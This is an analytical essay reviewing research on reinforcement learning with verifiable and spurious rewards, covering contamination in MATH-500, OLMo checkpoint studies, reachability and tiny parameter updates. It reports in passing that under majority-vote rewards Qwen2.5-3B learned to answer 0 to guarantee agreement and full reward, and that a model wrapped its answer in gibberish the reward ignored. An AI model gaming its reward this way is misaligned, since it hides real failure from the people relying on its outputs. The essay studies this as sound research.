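### Does the classification assume the conclusion?

The label "leaked" largely assumes, before any test of the model's layers, that an answer goes from wrong to right because the model remembers the correct one. The answer can also become right because the model stops repeating itself, puts its answer in a box or reasons better.

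The same rule labels some LiveMathBench problems as leaked, even though the benchmark is newer than the model. Yan and colleagues attribute the improvements on those problems to better formatting and to ability the model already had, partly because the same problems improve under correct, incorrect and random rewards. That explanation could also apply to many of the MATH-500 problems.

Chance also affects which problems are classified as leaked. A problem counts as leaked only if the untrained model got it wrong, yet in the layer experiment that model solved 78% of the leaked problems from MATH-500. Random sampling or a difference in test settings must account for this. Even if training changed nothing, a model that solves a problem half the time would get it wrong before training and right afterward a quarter of the time. The leaked group therefore probably includes many problems that the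 model could usually solve before training.

The selection also makes the leaked problems more sensitive to the interventions. Restoring old weights moves the model back towards its untrained state. The untrained model solved all the stable problems, so accuracy on them should barely fall. It failed the leaked problems at least once, so accuracy on them should fall if training improved anything, whether memory or formatting. Restoring layers 18 to 20 has a greater effect than restoring layers 21 and 22, perhaps partly because it changes three layers rather than two. Restoring other groups of three layers would show whether layers 18 to 20 are special.

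Yan and colleagues treat Minerva Math as contaminated and chose it partly because its scores rose so much. But in the partial-prompt test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of the benchmark's 272 problems when given the first 60% of the text. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, one-shot RLVR raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's Minerva score by more than 20 points. If the smaller model has memorized as little of Minerva as the larger one, a large gain is possible without much verbatim memory of the test.

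Some of the evidence doesn't depend entirely on the classification. Training made the model better at completing the missing text of leaked problems, whereas better formatting or reasoning would mainly improve its answers. The team also built a detector that checks the activations at layer 19 and suppresses the suspect neurons only when it finds signs of recall.

| Problems | Detector responded | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
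|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, wrong before and right after training | 79 of 128 | 100 | 85.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 30 | 30 |
| LiveMathBench | 0 of 100 | 21 | 21 |
| OlymMATH, easy | 0 of 100 | 7 | 7 |
| Omni-MATH | 3 of 100 | 36 | 35 |

The detector clearly responds differently to MATH-500 than to the newer benchmarks, though part of the difference may come from MATH-500's style or easier problems. Suppressing the neurons changed 19 of the 128 improved answers from right to wrong, so by this test recall was necessary for about 15% of them. The true share could be higher, because the team only halved the neurons' activity. It could also be lower, because all 128 answers were correct before suppression, and any disturbance can make some correct answers wrong. Suppressing an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would help to estimate how many answers changed for that reason.

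The results for other models only partly fit the recall account. Qwen3-8B also completes truncated problems, and its middle layers show a similar pattern when its answer is correct. But copying activations didn't reveal the same recovery, and the paper concludes that spurious rewards activate less memory in this model. Llama and OLMo showed no sign of the mechanism, but they also gained little from training, so their results can't show what the layers would look like in a model that improved without memorised answers.

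### Gains on problems that seem to be new

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues found gains from spurious rewards without signs of contamination on KOR-Bench, a benchmark designed to test reasoning independently of prior knowledge. Even when given 80% of the text of each Operation problem, neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B completed any of them exactly. The table shows the scores (%) after training on a separate set of logic puzzles. The Llama scores come from the instruction-tuned version.

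| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.2 | 60.4 |
| Correct | 82.4 | 76.0 |
| Incorrect | 60.8 | 70.0 |
| Random | 53.6 | 69.2 |
| Format | 37.2 | 68.8 |

The scores come in steps of 0.4 points, which implies 250 problems and a standard error of about 3 points. Qwen's gain of 26.4 points with random rewards is therefore far too large to come from the choice of problems, though it could vary between training runs. The format run gained only 10 points, so if it is a fair guide, format can explain only part of Qwen's gain, though it could explain nearly all of Llama's.

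The result was less consistent on KOR-Bench's Counterfactual problems, which the team also consider uncontaminated. Random rewards raised Qwen's score from 17.2% to 30.8%, but incorrect rewards lowered it to 12.8%.

The partial-prompt test can miss problems that a model saw in another form, so these results don't rule out contamination. Testing on newly generated problems does rule it out, and Mao and colleagues found that random rewards produced large gains on such arithmetic problems in some OLMo 2 runs. A model can therefore gain from a spurious reward without recalling test answers. The distilled Llama in *Exploration vs Exploitation* is weaker evidence, because it may have seen MATH-500 problems in training.

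Neither result shows what happened in Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500. Spurious rewards may strengthen recall in one model and a different habit in another, or both in the same model. The small, uncertain gains on AIME 2025 fit the recall explanation, but those problems are also harder than those in MATH-500, so a model that only learned to finish more of its answers would also gain less on them.

A more direct test would divide MATH-500 into problems that the untrained model can complete from the first 60% of their text and problems that it can't. If recall explains the gain, random rewards should mainly improve accuracy on the first group. The two groups would need to be similar in difficulty, and the test should average each model's accuracy over many responses per problem to reduce the effect of chance.

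### Using random rewards to check for contamination

*Olmo 3* (2025) uses random rewards to check for contamination. The developers trained the Olmo 3 base model with random rewards and found no gain on their benchmarks. They took this as a sign that they had removed the test problems from the earlier training data, because otherwise the training should have brought out memorised solutions.

This check can miss contamination or suggest it where there is none. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from the same contaminated base model, but Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that it gained little from spurious rewards. Conversely, Mao and colleagues saw large gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic in some intermediate versions of OLMo 3. The partial-prompt test looks for the memorised text itself and is better evidence when it finds a match, while a search of the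 training data can also find problems that the model was trained on but can't reproduce. The OLMo developers publish their training data, so others can run that search too.

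## Why do some models respond when others do not?

Qwen2.5-Math and Llama differ in architecture, pre-training data and later tuning, so comparing them can't show which difference makes a model improve when trained with random rewards or on a handful of problems. Mao and colleagues avoided this difficulty by starting reinforcement learning from many points in a single model's training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues first compared model families, then changed the earlier training of one Llama model to see whether it would respond differently to reinforcement learning.

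### One model at 37 points in its training

The Allen Institute for AI releases intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 2 as well as the finished models. Mao and colleagues used 37 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter version, all with the same architecture and size. Twenty-five come from pre-training, which covered 3,896 billion tokens, mainly web text. The other 12 come from mid-training, a much shorter stage on selected and more task-focused data.

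A program generated the arithmetic word problems from templates, 800 for training and 200 for testing. Each run trained only a small set of added parameters. It made 500 updates, each from four rollouts on one problem. The team did four runs from every checkpoint with correct rewards and eight with rewards decided by fair coin flips. The table shows three of the checkpoints (scores in %).

| Tokens so far | Before | Correct rewards, mean | Random rewards, mean | Random rewards, best run |
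|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3,896 billion (end of pre-training) | 2.5 | 82.0 | 6.8 | 13.0 |
| 5 billion into mid-training | 13.5 | 99.4 | 40.3 | 77.5 |

Early in pre-training, neither correct nor random rewards help, and Mao and colleagues call the model dormant. By the end of pre-training it is receptive, meaning that correct rewards work very well but random ones still do little. In mid-training, random rewards sometimes work too, and the team call this stage autodidactic, or self-taught. Four of the eight random-reward runs in the last row ended between 59% and 77.5%, and the other four between 2.5% and 17.5%.

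Models with the same score before reinforcement learning can gain very different amounts from it. OLMo 2 solved 3.5% of the test problems both after 462 billion tokens of training and after 839 billion. After reinforcement learning with correct rewards, runs from the earlier checkpoint averaged 5.3% and reached 8.5% at best, while runs from the later one averaged 31.1% and reached 55%. Even the worst run from the later checkpoint, at 16.5%, beat the best from the earlier one.

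The two checkpoints may still have differed in ways that this score does not measure, because it comes from greedy decoding, while GRPO learns from sampled responses. A model that is right in 3.5% of its samples gets at least one correct answer in about 13% of groups of four, compared with about 4% for a model that is right in 1%. The later checkpoint may have produced more correct answers to learn from.

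When a model starts to respond depends on the task, so the same model can improve in one subject and not in another. After 462 billion tokens of training, correct rewards barely helped with arithmetic but raised the model's score from 3% to about 97% on questions about invented people and cities, such as where someone's teacher lives. On short Python programming problems, correct rewards helped reliably only in mid-training.

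Two other models follow the same order. In SmolLM2-1.7B, another small open model, correct rewards began to work at the last of four checkpoints, and random rewards never worked. In OLMo 3, random rewards had little effect or lowered the average score at earlier mid-training checkpoints, but raised it from 30.0% to 47.7% at a late one.

Supervised fine-tuning showed a similar order. Training on full worked answers became effective at earlier checkpoints than training on the same answers with the numbers masked. Supervised fine-tuning uses neither clipping nor advantages, so the order may not be specific to GRPO. The evidence is rough, though, because Mao and colleagues recovered the fine-tuning scores from an older figure and had no results for individual runs.

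### Two learners, the same rollouts

A later checkpoint also generates better rollouts, which could explain why it gains more. *Exploration vs Exploitation* links gains from random rewards to the share of correct rollouts. To separate the effect of the rollouts from that of the model being trained, Mao and colleagues generated a fixed set of responses from each of two checkpoints, the last from pre-training and the first from mid-training, and trained both checkpoints on each set. They did 16 paired runs per set, and both checkpoints in a pair got the same responses with the same coin-flip rewards.

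| Rollouts from | Learner | Score before (%) | Mean gain (points) | Best final score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training checkpoint | Pre-training checkpoint | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Pre-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pre-training checkpoint | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

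The mid-training checkpoint gained more than the other learner from either set of rollouts, so the accuracy of the rollouts can't explain the difference between the two. Accuracy may still matter, because both learners gained more from the mid-training rollouts.

With the pre-training rollouts, however, the mid-training checkpoint's advantage comes almost entirely from one run. The run that went from 13.5% to 80.0% contributes 4.2 of the 4.5 points, and the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average, no more than the pre-training checkpoint did. The result with the mid-training rollouts depends less on a single run, since the best one contributes only 2.7 of the 13.7 points. But in that comparison the mid-training checkpoint was learning from its own responses and the pre-training checkpoint from another model's. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the learner matters, but weaker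 evidence of how much it matters.

### Prompts without a question

Mao and colleagues compared five kinds of training prompts, all with random rewards and the final mid-training checkpoint. One kind was the random-token prompts, and the best run trained on them rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Four of the five kinds kept the instruction to solve a math problem and put the answer on a separate line. The test always used real word problems with that instruction.

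| Training prompt | Runs | Best (%) | Mean (%) | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and real problem | 32 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 3 | 15 |
| Instruction and problem with its words shuffled | 16 | 55.5 | 15.6 | 2 | 6 |
| Instruction and unrelated exam question | 16 | 86.5 | 23.3 | 2 | 1 |
| Instruction and random tokens | 32 | 68.5 | 17.5 | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 23.0 | 20.4 | 0 | 0 |

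With the instruction, random tokens worked about as well as real problems. Training on random tokens without the instruction changed the parameters by about as much but had little effect on how the model answered word problems.

The instruction made both large gains and large losses possible. When random tokens followed it, the average run ended 3 points below the starting score, and a quarter of the runs fell to 5% or less. Mao and colleagues suggest that the instruction brings out useful behaviour, which random updates can then happen to reinforce. The losses suggest that the instruction also matters for a more basic reason. The test prompts contain it too, so whatever the model learns to do after it, good or bad, carries over to the test.

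Training prompts seem to matter for Qwen2.5-Math too. Mao and colleagues cite an experiment by Clay and colleagues in which random rewards improved the model when it trained on mathematics but hardly helped on MATH when it trained on ordinary chat prompts.

### Reachability

Mao and colleagues use these results to propose a new measure of a model. Reachability is how far training can take a model from its present state, given a fixed set of allowed procedures and a fixed budget:

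$$\operatorname{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A} \in \mathfrak{A}} \mathbb{E}_U\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0; U))\big].$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting checkpoint, $B$ the budget, $\mathfrak{A}$ the set of allowed procedures and $J$ the test score. $U$ is everything random in a run, such as the sampled responses and the coin flips. The formula averages each procedure's final score over this randomness, then takes the highest average (strictly, the least upper bound).

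Nobody can try every procedure, so the team use one of them, training with random rewards, as a probe. Its average gain is

$$\Delta_{\text{rand}}(\theta_0) = \mathbb{E}_U\big[J(\mathcal{A}_{\text{rand},B}(\theta_0; U))\big] - J(\theta_0),$$

which can't exceed the gain from the best allowed procedure and so gives a lower bound on it.

The probe is appealing because it assigns rewards by coin flip, so the reward carries no information about which answers are right. Researchers often test what knowledge a model contains by training a small classifier on its internal activations, but critics object that the classifier may learn the task from its labels instead of finding knowledge in the model. The coin-flip probe has no labels to learn from. Mao and colleagues prove that replacing the answer checker with any other would not change the distribution of training runs, because no training step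 uses the checker.

Their mathematics also shows how an update with no preferred direction can still depend on the model. For a group of $G$ rollouts to prompt $x$, the random-reward gradient $\hat g$ averages zero, but its covariance is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{a_G}{G}\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\top}\big], \qquad a_G = 1 - 2^{1-G}.$$

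The expectation describes which parameter directions most affect the probabilities of the model's own responses to that prompt. Random rewards therefore produce a random walk through the parameters, with the largest steps in directions that depend on the model and the prompt. If parameters that produce good behaviour lie nearby in those directions, some runs will reach them. The formula applies to the gradient before the optimiser rescales it, so it describes real training only approximately.

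Clipping played almost no part in these runs. In the checkpoint runs, including those on programming and lookup questions, only 519 of 318,000 steps had any token outside the clipping range. Shao and colleagues also saw a few large gains, many losses and little change on average when they switched clipping off.

### Does picking the best run bring the answers back in?

The proof applies to a run if nobody used scores to choose its settings or stopping point. The striking results, such as 68.5% (the best of 32 runs) and 77.5% (the best of eight), don't meet this condition, because finding the best run requires the answer key. Mao and colleagues calculate that choosing among eight runs reveals at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits about the checker, but they acknowledge that a single bit can be enough to distinguish an excellent run from a useless one.

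Three bits of information are too few for a model to learn arithmetic from, and the 77.5% run existed before anyone scored it. The run shows that a model able to solve most of these problems lay within 500 random updates of the starting checkpoint, but not that such training usually produces one. Reachability, as defined, concerns the usual result because it averages over runs.

By that standard, the effect of mid-training is much smaller. Over all 96 random-reward runs from the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average gain was 3.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.5. The last pre-training checkpoint gained 4.3 points. More than half of the mid-training runs, 55 of the 96, ended below their starting score. The average change at individual checkpoints ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, but each average comes from only eight widely scattered runs, and the standard error of the highest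 is about 12 points. It is uncertain whether mid-training raised the expected gain, but it did widen the range of outcomes, since 15 of its runs ended at 50% or more and none of the 200 pre-training runs did.

The best score also depends on the number of runs. At the final mid-training checkpoint, the best of the first eight runs reached 23.5%. After 24 more runs with the same settings, the best was 78.0%. Comparing the best random-reward run with the best correct-reward run therefore favors random rewards, which had twice as many runs.

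Before the main experiments, Mao and colleagues also used scores from 1,224 exploratory runs on mid-training checkpoints to choose the learning rate and the weight of a penalty term. They included this penalty only with random rewards. The penalty ignores correctness, but its average effect need not be zero, so a run with the penalty and no reward would be a useful control.

The scores also depend on answer format. Fifteen runs score above 50% under the main scorer, which accepts the last number in the response if it finds no marked answer. Under a stricter scorer that requires the answer line from the instruction, all 15 fall below 50%, and 11 score zero. These runs produced correct numbers without following the instruction.

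Some models that respond may mainly have learned to stop after answering. Before reinforcement learning, models often answer a question and then go on to invent another, so the lenient scorer picks up the wrong number. For OLMo 3 at the end of pre-training, ignoring everything after the first answer raises the score from 15.5% to 53%. Mao and colleagues accept that random rewards may only teach a model to deliver its answers more reliably.

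They also say that the order of the three stages follows from theory, because correct rewards must help at least as much as random ones. But their proof compares random rewards only with other procedures that don't use the checker, so it doesn't cover correct rewards. The order is therefore only an observation, and it needs evidence from more models.

### Learning from eight problems

Rahman and colleagues also studied small training sets. They trained Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and instruction-tuned Llama 3 models on 8, 32, 64, 512 or 2,048 problems. The problems came from mathematics, science and, for the larger models, two kinds of computer-generated puzzle. For each model, they chose problems at random from those it solved 1 to 15 times in 16 attempts. They made one update per step and included no entropy term in the loss, so they found gains without clipping or the entropy bonus that helped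 Wang and colleagues.

They describe each run by its saturation step, the first step at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its highest value in the run. They exclude the last 50 updates when looking for this step. The table shows the saturation step for runs on eight problems and the gain on MATH-500 up to that step.

| Training problems | Model | Saturation step | MATH-500 gain (points) |
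|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 25.3 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | 32.3 |
| Science | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | 7.3 |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 21.0 |
| Puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | 9.1 |

The Qwen models learned about as much from eight mathematics or science problems as from 2,048. The Llama models mastered their eight problems much sooner but improved less on other problems, and they needed at least 512 problems to improve substantially. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement also depended on the size of the training set when the problems were puzzles, which its pre-training had probably covered less.

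Rahman and colleagues conclude that a model learns something general when its training reward rises for a long time before saturating, and that it has memorised answers when the reward saturates quickly. Their results with wrong labels support the claim about memorisation. When they replaced some labels with the model's most common wrong answers, Llama's training reward on mathematics rose almost as fast as before, even with most labels wrong, so the model was fitting whatever answers it received. Its test scores were lower once half the labels were wrong. The Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels.

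The saturation step is a less reliable guide within a model family. Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated well before Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B but gained more on MATH-500 (42.6 points, according to an appendix table that does not match the main one). On SCP-Hard, a set of difficult science questions, however, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained more after training on mathematics (10.5 points, compared with 7.0).

Differences in prior training confound the comparison between families. The Qwen models were base models, which gain many points by learning to finish and box their answers, while the Llama models had already been through instruction tuning. The team also sampled at temperature 1.0 in their tests, which probably lowers the starting scores of base models more than those of instruction-tuned models. Llama may have gained less partly because it had fewer such faults to correct.

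Test scores usually rose by less than 3 points after saturation, which seems to conflict with the long post-saturation improvement that Wang and colleagues reported. But these runs used about 250,000 rollouts, an eighth as many as the longest one-problem runs, and left out the entropy term that Wang and colleagues found important for late gains.

When models were trained without labels and rewarded for agreeing with the majority answer, only the Qwen2.5-Math models made lasting improvements. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first, but its performance then collapsed. In one late response, it correctly calculated that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It had learned to answer 0 to different questions, which guaranteed agreement and full reward.

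### A predictor from before training

Rahman and colleagues found that Llama's responses to the training problems used a wider variety of approaches than Qwen's. They had first suspected that the Llama models saturated quickly because their responses were too alike.

In their view, Llama lacked faithful reasoning, meaning steps that support the final answer. They had OpenAI's o3 model judge 16 responses to each of the eight training problems at several points in training. In mathematics, far fewer of Llama's correct answers followed from the reasoning before them.

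Faithfulness alone didn't separate the models in the other subjects. Nearly all responses to science questions were faithful, and on the puzzles Qwen and Llama were about equally faithful. The team therefore measured the variety of approaches among faithful responses only, and the model that generalised best scored highest on this combined measure in all three subjects.

That result is interesting, but it is weak evidence that the measure can predict which models will respond. The team arrived at the combined measure after each part had failed on its own, and they tested it on only three models in mathematics and science and two on puzzles. The judgments also depend on another language model, o3. Other AI judges mostly agreed with it, but that check covered only a small sample from a single Qwen model. A stronger test would be to rank new models by this measure before training them.

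### Changing what Llama had learned

The team's follow-up experiment is better evidence because they deliberately changed a model's earlier training. They trained a copy of the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned both the original and the copy on the same 43,500 mathematics prompts, with either full reasoning traces or only final solutions. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning under three kinds of weak supervision. The table summarises the improvement on the test problems.

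| Training before reinforcement learning | Eight problems | 70% wrong labels | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final solutions | None | None | None |
| Reasoning traces | Modest | None | Modest |
| Mathematical text, then final solutions | None | Modest | None |
| Mathematical text, then reasoning traces | Largest | Largest | Largest |
| Meta's own instruction tuning | None | None | None |

All five versions have the same architecture and size, so nothing inherent in Llama prevents it from learning under weak supervision. Extra mathematics was not enough without examples of explicit reasoning, which raised the share of faithful responses and delayed saturation.

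The reasoning traces contained almost four times as many tokens as the final solutions, and they taught the model to write long responses. Part of the later gain could therefore come from learning to finish within the limit of 8,192 tokens per response. The result in the bottom row is also surprising given the earlier result, in which the same instruction-tuned model gained 10.8 points on MATH-500 from eight problems. The follow-up allowed longer responses, but it isn't clear that this explains the difference.

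### What the later training data contained

OLMo 2's mid-training data included problems much like those in the test. Mao and colleagues list among its contents the training problems of GSM8K, a public set of grade-school word problems, and similar material from TinyGSM-MIND. Large random-reward gains first appeared after only 5 billion tokens of mid-training, which added about 0.1% to the model's earlier training data. The content of the new data is therefore a more likely cause than its amount. But the rest of the data mixture and the learning-rate schedule changed at the same point, so the word problems may not be the only cause.

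This could explain why Shao and colleagues found that OLMo 2 models gained significantly only from correct rewards. Their tests used competition mathematics, while the mid-training material that Mao and colleagues point to is grade-school arithmetic. Large gains are also rare. At the final mid-training checkpoint, only 3 of 32 random-reward runs on real problems gained more than 10 points, so a study with a few runs would probably include none.

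Qwen2.5-Math had far more preparation of this kind. According to Rahman and colleagues, Alibaba trained the general Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens and then added about 1 trillion tokens related to mathematics, nearly 20 times what the team gave Llama. It is therefore unsurprising that Qwen2.5-Math responds so readily, but we can't determine from the token counts which part of the data matters. The extra text could have supplied mathematical knowledge, the habit of reasoning in code or the MATH-500 problems themselves, and any of these would make the model easier to improve on that test.

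The Llama experiment suggests that the form of the data matters as well as its subject, since 52 billion tokens of mathematics had little effect until the model was also trained on worked reasoning. The distilled Llama that improved with random rewards in *Exploration vs Exploitation* fits this pattern, because it had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's long solutions.

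## Does the training change the answer to one prompt or a general disposition?

The answer may depend on the model. In Rahman and colleagues' runs on eight problems, Llama seems to have learned mainly about those prompts, while the Qwen models changed how they respond to mathematics problems in general. A policy small enough to work out by hand shows how the same algorithm can produce both results.

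### A policy with two strategies

This policy is an illustration and doesn't describe any real model. It answers each problem with strategy A, which solves 60% of problems, or strategy B, which solves 30%. On prompt $x$ it chooses A with probability

$$p_x = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell_x}}, \qquad \ell_x = s + u_x.$$

The logit $\ell_x$ is 0 when both strategies are equally likely. It has a part $s$ shared by all prompts and a part $u_x$ that affects only prompt $x$. Both parts start at 0, so the policy initially uses each strategy half the time and solves 45% of problems.

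Now train the policy on a single prompt where A earns more reward than B. If the two strategies earn average rewards $\bar r_A$ and $\bar r_B$ there, the gradient with respect to the logit is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial \ell_x} = p_x(1-p_x)\,(\bar r_A-\bar r_B).$$

Because the logit is the sum of $s$ and $u_x$, both receive the same gradient, and at equal learning rates they rise by the same amount. If training raises the logit on the training prompt from 0 to 4, the policy uses A in 98.2% of its attempts at that prompt. On every other prompt, only the increase in $s$ applies, so the logit is 2 and the policy uses A 88.1% of the time. Its accuracy on unseen problems rises from 45% to 56.4% because it uses A more often, although neither strategy has improved.

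The gain shrinks if the prompt-specific part learns faster. In each row of the table, training stops when the logit on the training prompt reaches 4.

| Speed of $u_x$ relative to $s$ | Final value of $s$ | Use of A on the training prompt (%) | Use of A elsewhere (%) | Accuracy elsewhere (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (only $s$ learns) | 4 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 59.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 98.2 | 88.1 | 56.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 98.2 | 73.1 | 51.9 |
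| 9 | 0.4 | 98.2 | 59.9 | 48.0 |

Performance on the training prompt is the same in every row, so it doesn't show how much the policy has changed elsewhere. The number of steps needed to reach that performance is more informative. If $u_x$ learns nine times as fast as $s$, the logit reaches 4 in a fifth of the steps it needs at equal rates. By then the factor $p_x(1-p_x)$ has fallen from 0.25 to below 0.02, so later updates to the shared part are small. Rahman and colleagues' Llama results look similar, with quick saturation and small gains elsewhere, though Llama also had fewer formatting faults to correct.

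Adding training prompts helps most when prompt-specific learning is fast. Every update changes $s$, but each $u_x$ changes only when the model trains on prompt $x$. If $s$ and $u_x$ learn at the same rate, going from 1 training prompt to 100 raises accuracy on other prompts from 56.4% to 59.4%. If $u_x$ learns nine times as fast as $s$, the same change raises it from 48.0% to 59.3%. Faster prompt-specific learning could be why Llama needed many more problems than the Qwen models did.

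The policy also keeps improving after it has nearly mastered its training prompt. If the logit rises from 4 to 6 at equal rates, its use of A on that prompt rises from 98.2% to 99.8%, which would be hard to see on a training curve. Accuracy elsewhere rises from 56.4% to 58.6%. This may explain some of the post-saturation generalization that Wang and colleagues observed, along with the exploration they propose as a cause.

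With a random reward, $\bar r_A$ equals $\bar r_B$ and the expected gradient is zero, but individual runs still drift. A run that drifts to $s = 2$ solves 56.4% of unseen problems and one that drifts to $s = -2$ solves 33.6%, while the average across runs stays at 45%. The random-reward runs of Mao and colleagues were similarly scattered, with a few large gains, many losses and a small average change.

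### Comparing the predictions with the results

| Question | If learning is prompt-specific | If a disposition shifts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do other topics improve? | Hardly | Yes | Yes in mathematics, no across types of logic puzzle |
| Does the choice of training problem matter? | A lot | Little | Little for most problems, though the best beat the weaker ones by about 10 points |
| Do more problems help? | A lot | Little | Little for Qwen2.5-Math, a lot for Llama |
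| Which responses change? | Those to the training prompt | Those to all prompts | Both, in different ways |
| Which benchmarks improve? | Those close to the training problem | Those where the strengthened habit works | Older benchmarks more than AIME 2025 |

In mathematics, the results for Qwen2.5-Math mostly suggest that training changes a general disposition. If it changed only the answer to one prompt, it would be hard to explain why training on a precalculus problem helps with number theory, or why most problems work about equally well for training.

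The model's responses to test problems changed too. Wang and colleagues counted how many of them contained "rethink", "recheck" or "recalculate". This number rose in the runs on one problem, especially after about step 1,250, when responses to the training problem were also getting longer. Training on all 1,209 problems slightly reduced the number but produced similar scores. A habit can therefore spread from one prompt to others, but this one isn't necessary for the gain.

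The logic puzzles show that a disposition may be general within one kind of task and absent outside it. Training on a single puzzle helped with other puzzles of the same type only, and Wu and colleagues conclude that one-shot RLVR works only where a model is already strong in the task's domain. The toy policy can represent this with a third part, $c$, that only prompts of the same type share:

$$\ell_x = s + c_{\text{type}(x)} + u_x.$$

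If all three parts learn at the same rate and the logit on the training prompt reaches 4, each part equals 4/3. Accuracy then rises to 58.1% on other prompts of the same type and to 53.7% on prompts of other types. For the puzzles, $s$ would have to move much less than $c$. Mao and colleagues' random-token experiments suggest that the instruction to solve a maths problem can mark a type of task even when the prompt contains no problem.

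If spurious rewards increase recall of test problems, they do so by strengthening a general tendency to retrieve stored answers, because those problems weren't in the reinforcement-learning data. This tendency raises the score only on problems the model has already seen and stored something useful about, so the effect can resemble prompt-specific learning. A gain limited to older benchmarks is therefore compatible with a change in general disposition, but not with better reasoning in general.

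Both kinds of learning can occur in the same run. By step 1,860 of the wind-pressure run, the model wrote gibberish around its solution to the training problem but answered test problems in normal prose. The reward checks only the final answer, so it doesn't discourage the gibberish. In the toy policy, $u_x$ can keep changing in ways that don't affect the reward, while $s$ preserves a habit that helps on other problems.

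### How small can the change be?

If RLVR shifts a few habits that many prompts share, a small change to the model might be enough. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested this by training as few parameters as possible. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}.$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the largest components of $W$, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. GRPO trains only the numbers $v_i$, which many matrices throughout the network can share.

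In the best-known result, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K with 13 trained parameters, totaling 26 bytes. It is unclear whether this was a gain of about 15 points or about 3. The paper's text gives the untrained score as 76%, but its main table gives 88.2% for this model and 76.0% for the 3-billion-parameter version.

The harder benchmarks provide better evidence. The next table shows percentage scores after training on 8,523 of the hardest problems in a larger mathematics collection. The average is over six benchmarks.

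| Model | Trained parameters | MATH-500 | Average | Share of full average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 64.6 | 40.3 | – |
| | 13 | 74.6 | 50.1 | 66% |
| | 196 | 76.6 | 53.2 | 87% |
| | All (7.6 billion) | 78.2 | 55.2 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 | 63.6 | 37.2 | – |
| | 196 | 62.0 | 43.7 | 29% |
| | 392 | 74.8 | 52.8 | 70% |
| | 100,352 | 78.6 | 55.0 | 80% |
| | All (7.6 billion) | 80.2 | 59.5 | 100% |

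Morris and colleagues took the scores for the untrained and fully trained models from another study, so differences between test set-ups may affect the shares. For each update size, they tried seven learning rates and reported the score from the best one, averaged over three seeds.

Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each hold 208 bits, or one bit for every 41 training problems. They can't store thousands of separate answers, so the instruction-tuned model must be able to make most of its gain without learning individual problems. Ordinary training could still involve such learning, since it has billions of parameters to work with. A small update isn't necessarily general either, because memorising the single answer in one-shot RLVR also takes very little information.

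Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model with the best-known gains from random rewards, needed more trained parameters than the general instruction-tuned model, perhaps because it is a base model and has more separate faults to correct. Training 196 parameters improved its average score but not its MATH-500 score, so its full gain probably involves more than strengthening a single habit.

### Which parameters change?

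Ordinary RLVR can change every parameter, but many stay the same. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the parameters had not changed, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0% of the parameters were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps.

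The changes were spread over nearly all layers and were close to full rank, so they weren't confined to a few directions in each weight matrix. The team repeated two training runs, updating only the parameters that had changed the first time. In one, a reasoning model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% after the original training, so the other parameters seem to have contributed little.

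Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Training usually keeps a precise 32-bit copy of each weight but runs the model on a version rounded to 16 bits, often in a format called BF16. Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* that a typical weight in a 1.5-billion-parameter model has to move by about 0.00006 before its BF16 value changes. At a common learning rate, each update moves the weight by about 0.000001, so this takes about 60 updates in the same direction.

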